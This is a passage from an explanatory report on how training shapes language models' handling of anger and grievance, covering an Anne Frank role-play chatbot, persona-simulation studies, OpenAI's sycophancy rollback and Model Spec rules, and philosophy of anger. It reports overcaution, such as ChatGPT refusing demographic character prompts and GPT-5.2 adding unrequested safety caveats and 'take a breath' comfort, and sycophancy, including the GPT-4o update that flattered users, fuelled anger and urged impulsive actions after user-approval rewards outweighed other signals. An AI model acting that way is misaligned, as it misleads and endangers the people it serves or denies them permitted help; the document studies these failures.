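The lesson theme is a more plausible explanation. If it was something like tolerance, it could have led the chatbot to bring every question back to that topic, and the chatbot's question to Schönemann sounds like part of such a lesson. The teachers SchoolAI consulted also wanted the chatbot to steer students back to the topic. But the company's statement doesn't quote the instructions or the theme, so outsiders can't check how much they affected the chatbot's answers.

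The model's trained tone could have supplied the rest. Wilkins thought the chatbot, like other "OpenAI-style chatbots", was too courteous, vague and uplifting. The instruction to be brief didn't specify what to keep, and the model kept the uplifting parts. The correction is also some evidence for this explanation, because the new instructions made the chatbot more accurate but left the ending almost as hopeful. However, the old theme may still have been in place.

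The hope could also have come from the diary. One famous passage expresses the belief that "people are really good at heart", so even a faithful imitation of Frank would sometimes sound hopeful. But she wrote that in hiding, and the diary ends before she was sent to Bergen-Belsen. It therefore can't support the corrected answer, which has her hold the belief "despite the tragedy" and makes it sound like her judgment of what happened there.

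The corrected answer is much better history, but the Anne Frank character still accuses nobody. She says her family "were discovered and deported" without saying who did it. The Nazis, and any blame for them, appear only in the note.

SchoolAI could test the competing explanations by removing the theme and putting the same question to several models. If their answers still ended on hope, training would be a more likely cause than the theme. It might not be harmlessness training, which wouldn't obviously lead a model to shield the Nazis from blame. Training a model to be warm and encouraging seems more likely to produce such endings, especially in a chatbot meant for children.

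### Harriet Tubman and the word "resilient"

An earlier case involved Harriet Tubman, who escaped slavery in the United States and led others to freedom. In July 2023, Gillian Brockell of *The Washington Post* published an interview with a simulated Tubman on Khan Academy's learning tool, Khanmigo. According to the website 21Ninety, Brockell noticed "hints of her courage and piety" but struggled to get beyond the superficial facts people learn at school. The chatbot also failed some of the newspaper's accuracy tests.

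Brockell complained about shallowness and errors, so the interview is weaker evidence of lost anger than the Anne Frank case. Still, courage and piety are convenient qualities to keep in the portrayal, because a chatbot can praise them without mentioning what slaveholders did.

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, found something similar in descriptions of invented people. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with requests such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself", and collected 2,700 answers covering five ethnic groups and three genders. They looked for words significantly more common in descriptions of one group than in those of white people or men.

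"Resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour. GPT-4 wrote that one Black woman had eyes that "sparkle with an unspoken strength and resilience", although the prompt had not mentioned hardship. Presner's lab and Subbiah's team noticed the same word in models' accounts of real suffering. The models' stories about marginalised groups also tended to include phrases such as "worked hard".

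Calling someone resilient implies that something bad happened to them but leaves out who did it. A letter that called the tenant resilient would praise her for coping with the mould. Cheng and colleagues make the related argument that praising women for enduring bad conditions makes those conditions seem normal. They also cite research linking the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" with psychological distress and poor health.

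Sentiment scores would not reveal this, because the average description scored 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher is more positive. People who had written descriptions from similar prompts used a wider range of stereotypes, including insulting ones, while the models used only positive-sounding ones.

Cheng and colleagues suggest one way harmlessness training could produce this result. In a published rating guide, OpenAI asked raters whether an answer "denigrates a protected class". Describing a Black woman as resilient denigrates nobody, so raters following the guide would have had no reason to mark it down. But the guide was written for different models from those in the study. The stereotypes could also have come from the training text, since ethnic stereotypes in general have become less negative over time. The study didn't include a base model for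 comparison, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

The same study also has evidence that models kept some of the language of grievance. The words that set ChatGPT's Black characters apart included "racism", "discrimination", "systemic" and "fight", and GPT-3.5's included "justice" and "activism". ChatGPT's words came from only two of the six prompts, because it often refused the others on the grounds that describing someone by race promotes stereotyping. This safety measure prevented ChatGPT from writing many of these characters, but those it did write could still name injustices such as racism.

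### Speaking for a whole group

Some researchers and companies use models in place of people in surveys and product tests. They tell the model to answer as, for example, a Black woman living in America. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared such answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would.

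When asked what it is like to have a certain identity in America, the models often sounded more like outsiders imitating people with that identity than like the people themselves. The researchers applied six measures of similarity to four models, which gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people, so this doesn't happen only to marginalised groups. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

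Wang and colleagues think this happens because writers seldom state their own identity, so a text that mentions "a blind person" is often written by someone else. Names are more closely tied to authors. Calling the character "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man" usually brought the answers closer to what Black men had written about themselves.

The models' answers also varied less than people's. Wang and colleagues call this flattening, meaning that the members of a group all sound alike, not that they lose their anger. Their example shows that a model can also misrepresent people by overstating a grievance and reducing them to that one complaint. The models' non-binary characters often complained that others ignored their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used the same ones. One real participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter "a bit complicated".

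Safety training can't be the whole cause, because Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, one of the four models, also misportrayed groups and gave less varied answers than people did. Its developer had removed moralising and safety-minded answers from its training data. The GPT models gave especially uniform answers, which Wang and colleagues think is likely due to how OpenAI aligned them. If so, post-training makes the problem worse, although the GPT models also differed from the others in size and training data.

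Later research has found similar problems. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated respondents varied too little or caricatured groups, and one in which an ordinary statistical model did as well as the best simulated respondents. These studies mostly concern opinions rather than emotions. Simulated tenants could all agree that their landlord is negligent and still be much calmer about it than real tenants.

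### Less anger about masks

He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, did measure anger, though in models that are now several generations old. They had 36 models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion, and compared them with real tweets by American liberals and conservatives. One program scored each tweet for eleven emotions, including anger, disgust and optimism, and another scored its moral content. The researchers then calculated how closely a model $f$ matched a group $g$ across $n$ topics:

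$$S(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \mathrm{JSD}\big(\hat{D}(t_i),\, D(t_i)\big)\Big)$$

- $\hat{D}(t_i)$ is the mix of emotions in the model's tweets on topic $t_i$.
- $D(t_i)$ is the mix in the group's tweets on the same topic.
- JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

A score of 1 would be a perfect match. Nearly every model matched both liberals and conservatives less well than the two groups matched each other. The score doesn't show the direction of the mismatch, so a model that was much too angry could score as badly as one that was much too cheerful.

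In tweets about mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and a chat version of Llama 2 expressed much less anger and disgust than people did, and much more optimism. They also wrote more about caring for others and less about harming them. He et al. illustrate how much this can matter with two tweets in favour of masks. One calls every mask "a badge of honor", while the other accuses people who go without one, saying that "every choice to ditch the mask deepens the crisis".

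This is the most direct evidence here that chatbots replace accusation with encouragement. He and colleagues hypothesize that developers, worried about risks, trained the models to "relentlessly convey optimism." Base models also matched people poorly, but they got a different prompt. Theirs introduced a tweet in which "it's said that" something is the case, while the chat models had to share their own thoughts, which may have made their answers milder.

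Partisan Twitter is also a poor standard for how angry a model should be, because some of the anger about masks was mistaken, like that of the person in Osler's example who is indignant at a stranger with a medical reason for not wearing one. When He and colleagues asked the models for a conservative's tweet, negative emotions increased and the mix of emotions became more like that of real tweets. They see this as a bias that links conservatives with negativity. It also means that training had not removed the anger, since a few words in the prompt could bring some of it back.

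### Imitating real users

Later studies gave models more information about the people they were imitating. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. The prompt included a description of the user that ChatGPT had written from 100 of their replies. A classifier trained to tell the models' replies from real ones was right at least 85% of the time.

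Toxicity was one of the most useful clues for telling nearly every model's replies from people's. The replies also differed in how much they used words for optimism, affection and positive emotion, and on Reddit in words for aggression. These differences in emotional tone don't by themselves show that the models were too mild. The method could also have softened the replies, because ChatGPT's description of an angry user may already have been politer than the user.

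Base models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones, which suggests that post-training makes replies less human. But the base models were not clearly better at emotion. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, two of the hardest to detect, were among the models whose emotional and topical vocabulary differed from people's in the most ways. They may have copied the surface style of social media without reproducing what people felt strongly about.

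People are worse than classifiers at detecting AI-written text. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people mistook AI-written Reddit conversations for real ones 39% of the time, even though the models were weak at emotionally charged discussion and personal stories. A student might likewise find a simulated victim convincing and not notice the missing anger.

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite problem. The researchers had six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families imitate 1,186 real users who had argued about the 2024 American presidential election. In one condition, the prompt included only whether the user leaned Democrat, Republican or neither. In the other, it included the user's nickname, profile and a sample of past tweets.

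When given only the political label, most models wrote replies from across the political spectrum, many of them neutral. Once they had the tweets, the models sounded more partisan and more toxic than the people they were imitating. DeepSeek's imitations of Republicans took a Republican position about 45% of the time with the label and 95% with the tweets. The models exaggerated users on both sides, especially right-leaning ones, and made neutral users sound partisan.

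Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to how developers train models, not to the design of the prompts. Training may well contribute, but the same models behaved very differently in the two conditions, so the information in the prompt clearly matters. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training makes a model incapable of hostility. They are weaker evidence about moral anger, because a model can produce insults and partisan hashtags without saying what anybody did wrong.

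The contrast suggests that a chatbot playing Anne Frank might sound less trite and sentimental if it were given pages of her diary, but it might also exaggerate a few of her striking traits. To make the portrayal more accurate, developers would therefore have to compare its answers with the diary rather than just ask it for more anger.

### Post-training and human behaviour

The largest comparison of base and post-trained models is Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. At each point where a participant had responded, they checked how much probability a model gave to that response:

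$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{response}_i)$$

A lower score means a better prediction. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to what the person did, that response adds 0.69 to the sum, while a probability of 0.25 adds 1.39.

Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families almost always predicted people less accurately than their base versions did. Binz and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. It was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These differences are very consistent but slight, since even 0.2 is usually considered small. The gaps have also grown, for example from 0.02 in the second generation of instruction-tuned Qwen models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

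The study provides almost no evidence about anger. The experiments it added to an earlier collection mostly involve gambling, learning from rewards, economic games, memory and language. A few concern feelings or morals, including momentary happiness, emotions in competitive games and whom a self-driving car should save, but none of the listed tasks tests anger. A model could get worse at predicting which slot machine someone will choose without losing the ability to write an angry letter.

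Harmlessness training is also an unlikely explanation for the general effect, since even teaching a model to process images made it slightly less human-like. Binz and colleagues think the cause is that developers reward useful or correct answers, while people make mistakes and rely on rules of thumb. Post-training can also make a model more human-like. Centaur, a model that researchers trained on results from psychology experiments, predicted people's behaviour better on new tasks (*d* = 0.28). Developers could, in principle, train a model on real writing by wronged people.

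Telling a model a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis barely changed its predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. These facts may not matter much when someone is judging whether "seaplane" is a word, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a short description of a victim lets a model speak as that particular person.

### Whether a model should speak for victims at all

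Schönemann objected to the chatbot itself as well as its reply about blame. He called it "a kind of grave-robbing" and said it broke every premise of Holocaust education. Critics of the Tubman interview also objected to the whole concept. The writer Kaitlyn Greenidge rejected the idea that an algorithm could "approximate the consciousness of one of our greatest liberators". On this view, an Anne Frank chatbot that raged at the Nazis would be no better, because its rage would be invented too, like the forgiveness.

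Wang and colleagues make the argument more generally. Outsiders have a long history of speaking for marginalised people and getting their wishes wrong. For instance, relatives and carers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment when autistic people themselves wanted less stigma and better accommodations. Wang and colleagues consider the harm greatest when a question can only be answered from experience, such as what it is like to belong to a group. Answering what it is like to suffer a wrong also requires experience. A simulated answer would also be a poor substitute for real accounts of racism that moderation systems have removed.

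SchoolAI defends role-play as a way to engage students. It says teachers love using the historical figures and find them "mostly accurate", though the teachers it asked already used them. It also promised guidelines for figures connected with the Holocaust and slavery, and an advisory board whose first task would be to decide when role-play is appropriate. Few people think novelists and actors should all stop inventing words for the dead, but a novelist chooses each line and can answer for it, while nobody at SchoolAI chose the line about blame.

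The objection is weaker when the chatbot isn't impersonating a real person, or when a living person has asked for the words. An invented tenant in a story can be as angry as the plot requires, and a real tenant who asks for a letter can cross out anything she didn't mean before she sends it. Wang and colleagues also accept simulated people in some research, such as pilot studies or work that would expose real participants to distressing material. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models could refuse to write characters defined only by a demographic group, but such a broad refusal would also hinder people writing fiction about racism.

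When a real victim left a record, it is simpler for a chatbot to answer as itself. If asked who killed Anne Frank, it could say that the Nazis deported her to a concentration camp, where she died of typhus, and then quote what she wrote about them. Students would then read Frank's own anger and hope, in the proportions she gave them. The note about the Nazi regime, the most informative part of SchoolAI's corrected answer, is already in the chatbot's own voice.

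## How ChatGPT answers angry and grieving users

ChatGPT's replies to angry or grieving users can inflame the feeling, respect it or try to calm it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has had to correct these replies in opposite directions. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and sometimes fuelled their anger. By early 2026 users were complaining that a newer model, GPT-5.2 Instant, told them to "take a breath" when they only wanted information. OpenAI blames the first failure partly on training that rewarded users' approval, so post-training can lead a model to inflame anger as well as dampen it.

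### Acknowledging anger, agreeing with it and calming it

Suppose the tenant tells ChatGPT about the mould before she writes to her landlord, and adds that she is going to stop paying rent. Here are some invented replies:

| What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges the anger | "You warned them three times and now he's in hospital. Of course you're furious." |
| Agrees with the accusation | "Your landlord is to blame for this." |
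| Endorses the plan | "Stop paying. They don't deserve a penny." |
| Tries to lower the anger | "Take a breath. You're not a bad mother." |

An assistant can acknowledge her anger without deciding who is right, because the anger makes sense if her account is true. Agreeing with the accusation takes more evidence, since her account alone doesn't establish whether the landlord sent someone round or whether the mould caused the boy's illness. Endorsing the plan is riskier still, because she could lose her home over rent arrears even if she is right about everything else.

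The calming reply doesn't mention the landlord. It treats her anger as the problem and reassures her about a fear she never mentioned. A judge scoring replies for empathy might well rate it as highly as the first reply, since both respond to how she feels. A single empathy score would not show the difference that matters most to her.

### The update that fuelled anger

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company changed the system prompt on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the replies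 "overly supportive but disingenuous".

This could happen because of how OpenAI trains its models. After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

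Some invented numbers show how that works. Say the main signal gives 0.8 to a reply that questions the tenant's plan to withhold rent and 0.5 to a reply that cheers her on. The thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9, because people enjoy having their plans endorsed. If $w$ is the weight on the thumbs signal and $1-w$ the weight on the main one, the total scores are:

$$\text{questions the plan} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w = 0.8 - 0.4w$$

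$$\text{cheers her on} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

The cheering reply scores higher once $w$ is above 0.375. Giving users' approval a bit too much weight is enough to make the model encourage angry people to act rashly, even if nobody decided that it should.

This is some evidence against the idea that training on human preferences always makes a model blander. People who judge somebody else's summary may prefer a calm one, but people who are angry may prefer an answer that agrees with them. The same general method could then reduce anger in summaries and encourage it in answers to angry users, depending on whose preferences the model is trained on.

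OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not publish a comparison that removed only the thumbs signal. It also gave no example of a reply that fuelled anger, so we can't tell how many of the users had a real grievance. But a model that agrees with everyone isn't much help even to those who did. If the tenant would have got the same support for a baseless complaint, she can't use that support to judge how strong her case is.

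OpenAI's tests mostly failed to catch the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users had reacted well. User approval is a bad way to judge replies to angry people, since the same kind of approval had probably caused the problem. OpenAI has since said that it will treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

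Training a model to be warm may also make it more sycophantic. Nature's *Friendlier LLMs tell users what they want to hear* reports that a model trained to respond warmly is more likely to give incorrect information and reinforce conspiracy beliefs. In the steering tests on Claude, adding "loving" or "calm" also made its replies more sycophantic.

The conspiracy result is relevant to grievances because many conspiracy beliefs accuse somebody of a terrible wrong, and the people who hold them are often sincerely angry about it. A model that reinforces such a belief is endorsing moral anger aimed at the wrong target. But the finding is about what happens when developers train for warmth, and it doesn't imply that every warm reply has to be wrong. For example, a model can tell a user "Of course you're furious" without making any claim about the landlord.

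### From de-escalation to "take a breath"

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI paid more attention to users in distress. It had noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year before. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025, with guidance from mental health experts, to detect signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately. One aim was for ChatGPT to "de-escalate conversations" and, where needed, refer people to crisis services. OpenAI had already been sending sensitive parts of conversations to its slower reasoning models, and it reported that GPT-5 Instant now handled them as well as those models did.

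De-escalation is a sensible goal when someone may be about to hurt themselves. But "I can't take this any more" could come from a person in danger or from a tenant who has phoned the same office nine times. A model that gets better at detecting danger can still misread the tenant, and being told to calm down is especially galling for someone whose complaint is that nobody listens.

Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that by early 2026, people on Reddit felt "infantilized" when GPT-5.2 Instant assumed they were panicking. Phrases such as "you're not broken" and "stop spiraling" annoyed them, and one user commented that telling people to calm down has never calmed anybody. Some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

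Reddit complaints can't show how often ChatGPT talked like this, and people who didn't mind had little reason to post. But OpenAI accepted the criticism, writing in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the older model could come across as "overbearing or making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions".

The distress training may have caused this, since the order of events fits. If it did, this would be one of the clearer cases of training against harm making a model worse at dealing with ordinary anger. But GPT-5.2 was a later model than the one OpenAI trained in October, and the company has not connected the two. The system prompt also played some part in the model's tone, because in January 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality with a new system prompt meant to make it more conversational. OpenAI made a further update in February, aiming for replies that were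 "more measured and grounded in tone". Complaints continued after both changes.

Samaa TV's *OpenAI finally fixes ChatGPT's annoying calm down tone* links the cautious manner to several lawsuits that OpenAI was facing. Lawsuits would give any company a reason to prefer an irritating reply to a dangerous one, but they don't show what OpenAI changed. OpenAI could test whether the distress examples caused the caution by training two copies of the model, one without those examples, and comparing their replies to the same angry messages with the same system prompt.

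### What changed in GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and published its answers to some questions alongside another model's. One user had asked, "why can't i find love in san francisco".

| | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." | "A lot of people struggle with dating in San Francisco" |
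| Later reassurance | "None of those mean you're unlovable." | "Not a personal failure." |
| The user's part in it | Perhaps "dating inside too narrow a social bubble" | "You might not be the problem" |

OpenAI says that the new model gets straight to the answer without the unhelpful opening. The model does drop that line, but its first sentence still includes the old reassurance, now about people in general instead of the user, that the difficulty is "not usually because there's something wrong with them". This is still an improvement, because it no longer implies that the user had been wondering whether they were broken.

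In another respect the newer reply may be worse. GPT-5.2 suggested that the user might be choosing the same kind of unavailable partner each time, and it offered to work out the problem "instead of just blaming the city". GPT-5.3 mostly blamed the city. It added that dating there is harder for "high-quality people", and then credited the user with wanting authenticity and depth. (It may have drawn on earlier conversations, since it also knew that the user was moving to New York. OpenAI had found after the GPT-4o episode that stored memories sometimes make sycophancy worse.)

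So in this example, the model that calmed the user less also agreed with them more. A single pair of answers chosen by the company can't establish a trend, and nobody in it is angry. But it suggests a risk in fixing tone by removing phrases that users dislike, because people complain when an assistant patronises them but are less likely to complain when it tells them the fault isn't theirs.

Another pair of answers concerned long-distance archery. GPT-5.2's answer opened with a long explanation of what it wouldn't help with, in case the user meant to hit a real target, while GPT-5.3's included questions about the bow and the wind. OpenAI presents the preachy caution and the overbearing comfort as separate problems, but both were responses to a danger that the user hadn't mentioned, either to other people or to the user's own state of mind.

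Later in March, OpenAI improved the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant's follow-ups and cut down on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". In May 2026, it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to sound more natural in everyday conversation. These changes concern style in general, so they don't show whether newer models have become better at answering an angry person.

### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI publishes the behaviour it is aiming for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October 2025, already had rules against both of these failures. The company has updated it since, mainly with principles for teenage users and, in August 2026, with clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. Several of the October rules would affect a reply to the tenant:

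| Rule | From the October 2025 wording | What it would mean for the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Be rationally optimistic | "It doesn't sugar-coat things or overly soften its responses." | The assistant looks for a next step and doesn't promise a happy outcome. |
| Be warm | Friendly without "lapsing into therapy speak" | It doesn't tell her that she isn't broken. |
| Avoid being condescending | No "over-explaining or diagnosing" | It doesn't tell her that she is spiralling. |
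| Don't be sycophantic | "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user" | It tells her if part of her case looks weak. |
| Avoid overstepping | Leave alone whatever the user "didn't ask to be changed" | If she asks for a spelling check, the accusation stays. |

The last of these is the most useful rule for anyone worried about flattening. It covers requests to transform a text, such as translating or reformatting it, and in a live chat the assistant may point out a problem but shouldn't quietly fix it. An assistant following the rule could tell the tenant that her threat might hurt her case, but it couldn't drop the sentence about the landlord leaving her son to breathe mould while correcting her commas. The rule protects her less if she asks the assistant to "polish" the letter, because the assistant then has to decide what polishing includes.

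The optimism rule is more ambiguous. OpenAI says the assistant should be "generally hopeful and positive", but adds that this doesn't mean putting a cheerful spin on things. In its example, a user is bad at drawing faces. The good reply agrees that faces are hard and suggests exercises, while the bad one tells the user that they are probably better than they think. Similarly, a good reply to the tenant would offer hope without weakening her complaint. It would agree that her situation is serious and tell her about the 24-hour deadline.

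OpenAI also has a rule about moral questions. By default, the assistant should set out the relevant context "without taking a stance", but it should clearly condemn fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery and genocide, and answer plainly when there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". If a tenant truthfully says that a landlord ignored three reports of dangerous mould, it's hard to think of a valid opposing perspective, so the assistant could reasonably say that the landlord was wrong. It could also treat the matter as a dispute between two parties and explain the pressures that housing associations face, but the tenant would probably hear that as taking the landlord's side.

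On sensitive subjects, the assistant should also avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting. That would stop it from using "heartless" in its own voice but still let it write "did nothing after three reports", which is more damaging.

She can change most of this by asking. In one of OpenAI's examples, an increasingly frustrated user says they don't want to hear both sides, and the assistant agrees to present things from the user's perspective from then on. The assistant should also generally write an argument for any point on a spectrum of opinion when asked, and a one-sided letter to a landlord is a very mild case of that.

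How explicitly the tenant has to ask depends on the rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the assistant can relax "guideline" defaults in response to hints, such as the way a person writes, but needs an explicit instruction to drop "user" defaults. The October version of the Spec lists warmth and professionalism as guideline defaults, and optimism and objectivity as user defaults. A furious message could therefore get the tenant a blunter reply without her asking for one, but she would have to tell the assistant if she wanted a reply without optimism or balance.

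OpenAI's example about a teenager comes closest to showing the difference between acknowledging anger and agreeing with it. The teenager is angry at being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late. OpenAI rejects one reply for lecturing about responsibility and another for mocking the parents and suggesting that the teenager sneak out of the window. The reply it recommends says that being grounded "does feel harsh in the moment" and adds that such stories tend to become "a funny footnote later". This reply acknowledges the anger and tries to calm it a little, without taking a position on the parents' decision.

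That works because little is at stake. The same steps would insult the tenant, whose son's illness won't become a funny story later. A model that learned this tone from small grievances and applied it to large ones would sound much as GPT-5.2 did to the people who complained about it.

### Rules and behaviour

GPT-5.2's comforting phrases broke OpenAI's rule on therapy speak, which the company had published before anyone complained about the phrases. The written rules are therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wants but much weaker evidence of what its models do. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow these rules, partly because training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can never cover every situation.

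*SpecEval* (2025) tested how closely 16 models from six developers followed more than 100 such rules. One language model wrote the test prompts and another judged the answers. Compliance differed by up to 20% between developers. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke the rule on rational optimism by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more balanced encouragement.

Tone scores would probably miss optimism that takes the form of an unrealistic guarantee. Telling a tenant "They'll have to fix this by tomorrow" sounds firm and takes her side completely. But if it isn't true, she may wait for a repair that never comes instead of asking for somewhere else to stay.

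Both models in that example are old now. In OpenAI's own tests, its later models follow the rules more closely. The company believes most of the improvement is real, though older models are at a slight disadvantage because they are tested against newer rules. The scores are also averages over hundreds of rules, so they are a poor measure of how a model treats angry users, and GPT-5.2 could have scored well while still telling people to take a breath.

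### Replies to grief

OpenAI's rules include a recommended reply to a user whose father died last year, who is still having a hard time and feels that their friends are tired of hearing about it. The reply says it is "completely natural" to still be thinking about him, and that it can be isolating "when it seems like others expect you to 'move on'". It then suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal, a photo album or planting a tree, and offers to listen.

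This reply doesn't turn the grief into optimism by saying that time heals or that the father would want the user to be happy, and it doesn't set a date by which the grief should be over. The phrase "when it seems like" is also well chosen, because it acknowledges the user's loneliness without confirming that the friends are fed up. The reply that OpenAI rejects tells the user that the friends "probably are" fed up, and that the user can either dwell on the loss or move forward.

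But the recommended reply moves rather quickly from sympathy to suggesting projects, which the user hadn't asked for. Their trouble was that nobody wanted to hear about their father any more. The reply offers five other outlets before it offers to hear about him, and it never asks what he was like. Although every sentence in it is kind, someone could fairly take it as coming from one more listener trying to move them along.

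OpenAI's poetry example shows an alternative to this comforting language. The company asked both Instant models for a short, moving poem about a Philadelphia mailman's last day before retirement. GPT-5.2 wrote that his hands trembled from "the tenderness of leaving". GPT-5.3 described the post he had carried for forty years, including "births, apologies, court summons", and ended with the lid of a box closing. OpenAI preferred the second poem because it builds emotion from details. A reply to a grieving person could do the same by mentioning something they had said about their father instead of making a general remark about how complicated grief is.

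Grieving or lonely users sometimes blame other people. In another example, a user feels like giving up on people because their friends never understand them. OpenAI's recommended reply is sympathetic but disputes the complaint, saying that friends don't always get it right away, "but that doesn't always mean they don't care". The rejected reply agrees that people let you down and suggests relying on the chatbot instead.

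Here OpenAI deliberately has the assistant soften a grievance, under a rule that users can't switch off. It has a good reason, since a chatbot that agreed with every complaint about a user's friends could become the only one the user talks to. GPT-4o's April update was agreeable in a way that could isolate users like this. The complaint "they never understand me" is also vague enough that it's fair for the assistant to question it gently.

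The doubt would be less fair if the user had said what the friends did. Suppose they had skipped the father's funeral to go to a concert, then complained that the user was no fun any more. If the assistant replied, "That doesn't always mean they don't care," it would be making excuses for people it knows only from an account of their bad behavior. It could say that what they did was hurtful and ask whether there is anyone else who knew the father. That would still encourage contact with other people, as the rule intends, without disputing that the friends were to blame.

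## When a model should tone anger down

Whether an assistant should calm an angry person depends partly on what the anger is good for. Amia Srinivasan, Audre Lorde and Myisha Cherry defend anger at injustice, while Martha Nussbaum thinks people should move past it. But even Nussbaum's argument is no reason for a model to delete the wrong, or the person responsible, from someone's complaint.

### Anger that is justified but does no good

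In 1965 the writer James Baldwin debated the conservative editor William F. Buckley at the Cambridge Union on whether the American dream had come at the expense of Black Americans. Buckley agreed that the situation was "dastardly", but asked where agitating about it would get anyone and warned that a confrontation would end in a fight. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) calls this kind of advice the counterproductivity critique, the argument that victims should not get angry because anger will only make things worse for them.

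Srinivasan accepts, for the sake of argument, that anger generally makes things worse, but she argues that this doesn't settle whether the anger is apt, meaning a fitting response to what happened. Suppose an unfaithful lover tells you not to get angry because your anger will only lead to more cheating. That may be true, but it doesn't address your complaint, and it gives you another reason to be angry.

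On her account, which she says is incomplete, anger is apt only under these conditions:

- Somebody really did something morally wrong.
- The angry person knows about it.
- That wrong is what made them angry.
- The anger is in proportion to it.

Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, holds that a person's anger can be justified even when their own reason for being angry differs from the fact that justifies it. If Fakhoury is right, an assistant shouldn't dismiss a user's anger just because the user explains it badly.

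Srinivasan compares apt anger with appreciating beauty. Somebody who knew all about an injustice and felt nothing would be missing something, even if they always acted correctly. By getting angry, people also call on others to recognise the wrong. A victim whose anger would backfire therefore has to choose between these benefits of anger and their own safety. Srinivasan calls this forced choice "affective injustice", a second wrong on top of the original one.

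She illustrates the choice with a parent advising a young Black daughter who is regularly sexually harassed at school. Telling the girl to stay calm makes her responsible for managing the problem, but telling her to hold on to her anger could sacrifice her to a cause.

Srinivasan allows that prudence might sometimes outweigh the girl's reasons to show her anger, but she argues that critics must explain why it should. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds her case persuasive but points out that judging whether anger is apt requires an independent theory of morality. That is a serious difficulty for a model that has to decide whose anger to preserve.

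Whether anger is apt can be a political judgement. In Srinivasan and Law's interview *The Aptness of Anger* (2025), Srinivasan says that some Trump voters are angry about real economic insecurity but direct that anger at migrants, racial minorities and trans people rather than at the "capitalist oligarchs" she blames. Someone with different politics would judge the same anger differently, so a model that preserved only the anger it classed as apt would favour one political side.

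### Anger as knowledge and motive

In *The Uses of Anger*, Lorde (1981) describes speaking angrily at an academic conference, where a white woman replied, "don't say it too harshly or I cannot hear you". Lorde asks whether the obstacle was her manner or the threat that the woman's life might have to change. She argues that anger is "loaded with information and energy". Listeners can learn from it what they are doing to somebody, and the angry person can draw strength from it to act. She distinguishes anger, which aims at change, from hatred, which aims at destruction.

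Lorde also told her audience, "what you hear in my voice is fury, not suffering". Post-training moved Claude's emotion readings from outrage towards sadness. If an assistant did the same to Lorde's speech, the result could be just as emotional, but her accusation would become an appeal for sympathy.

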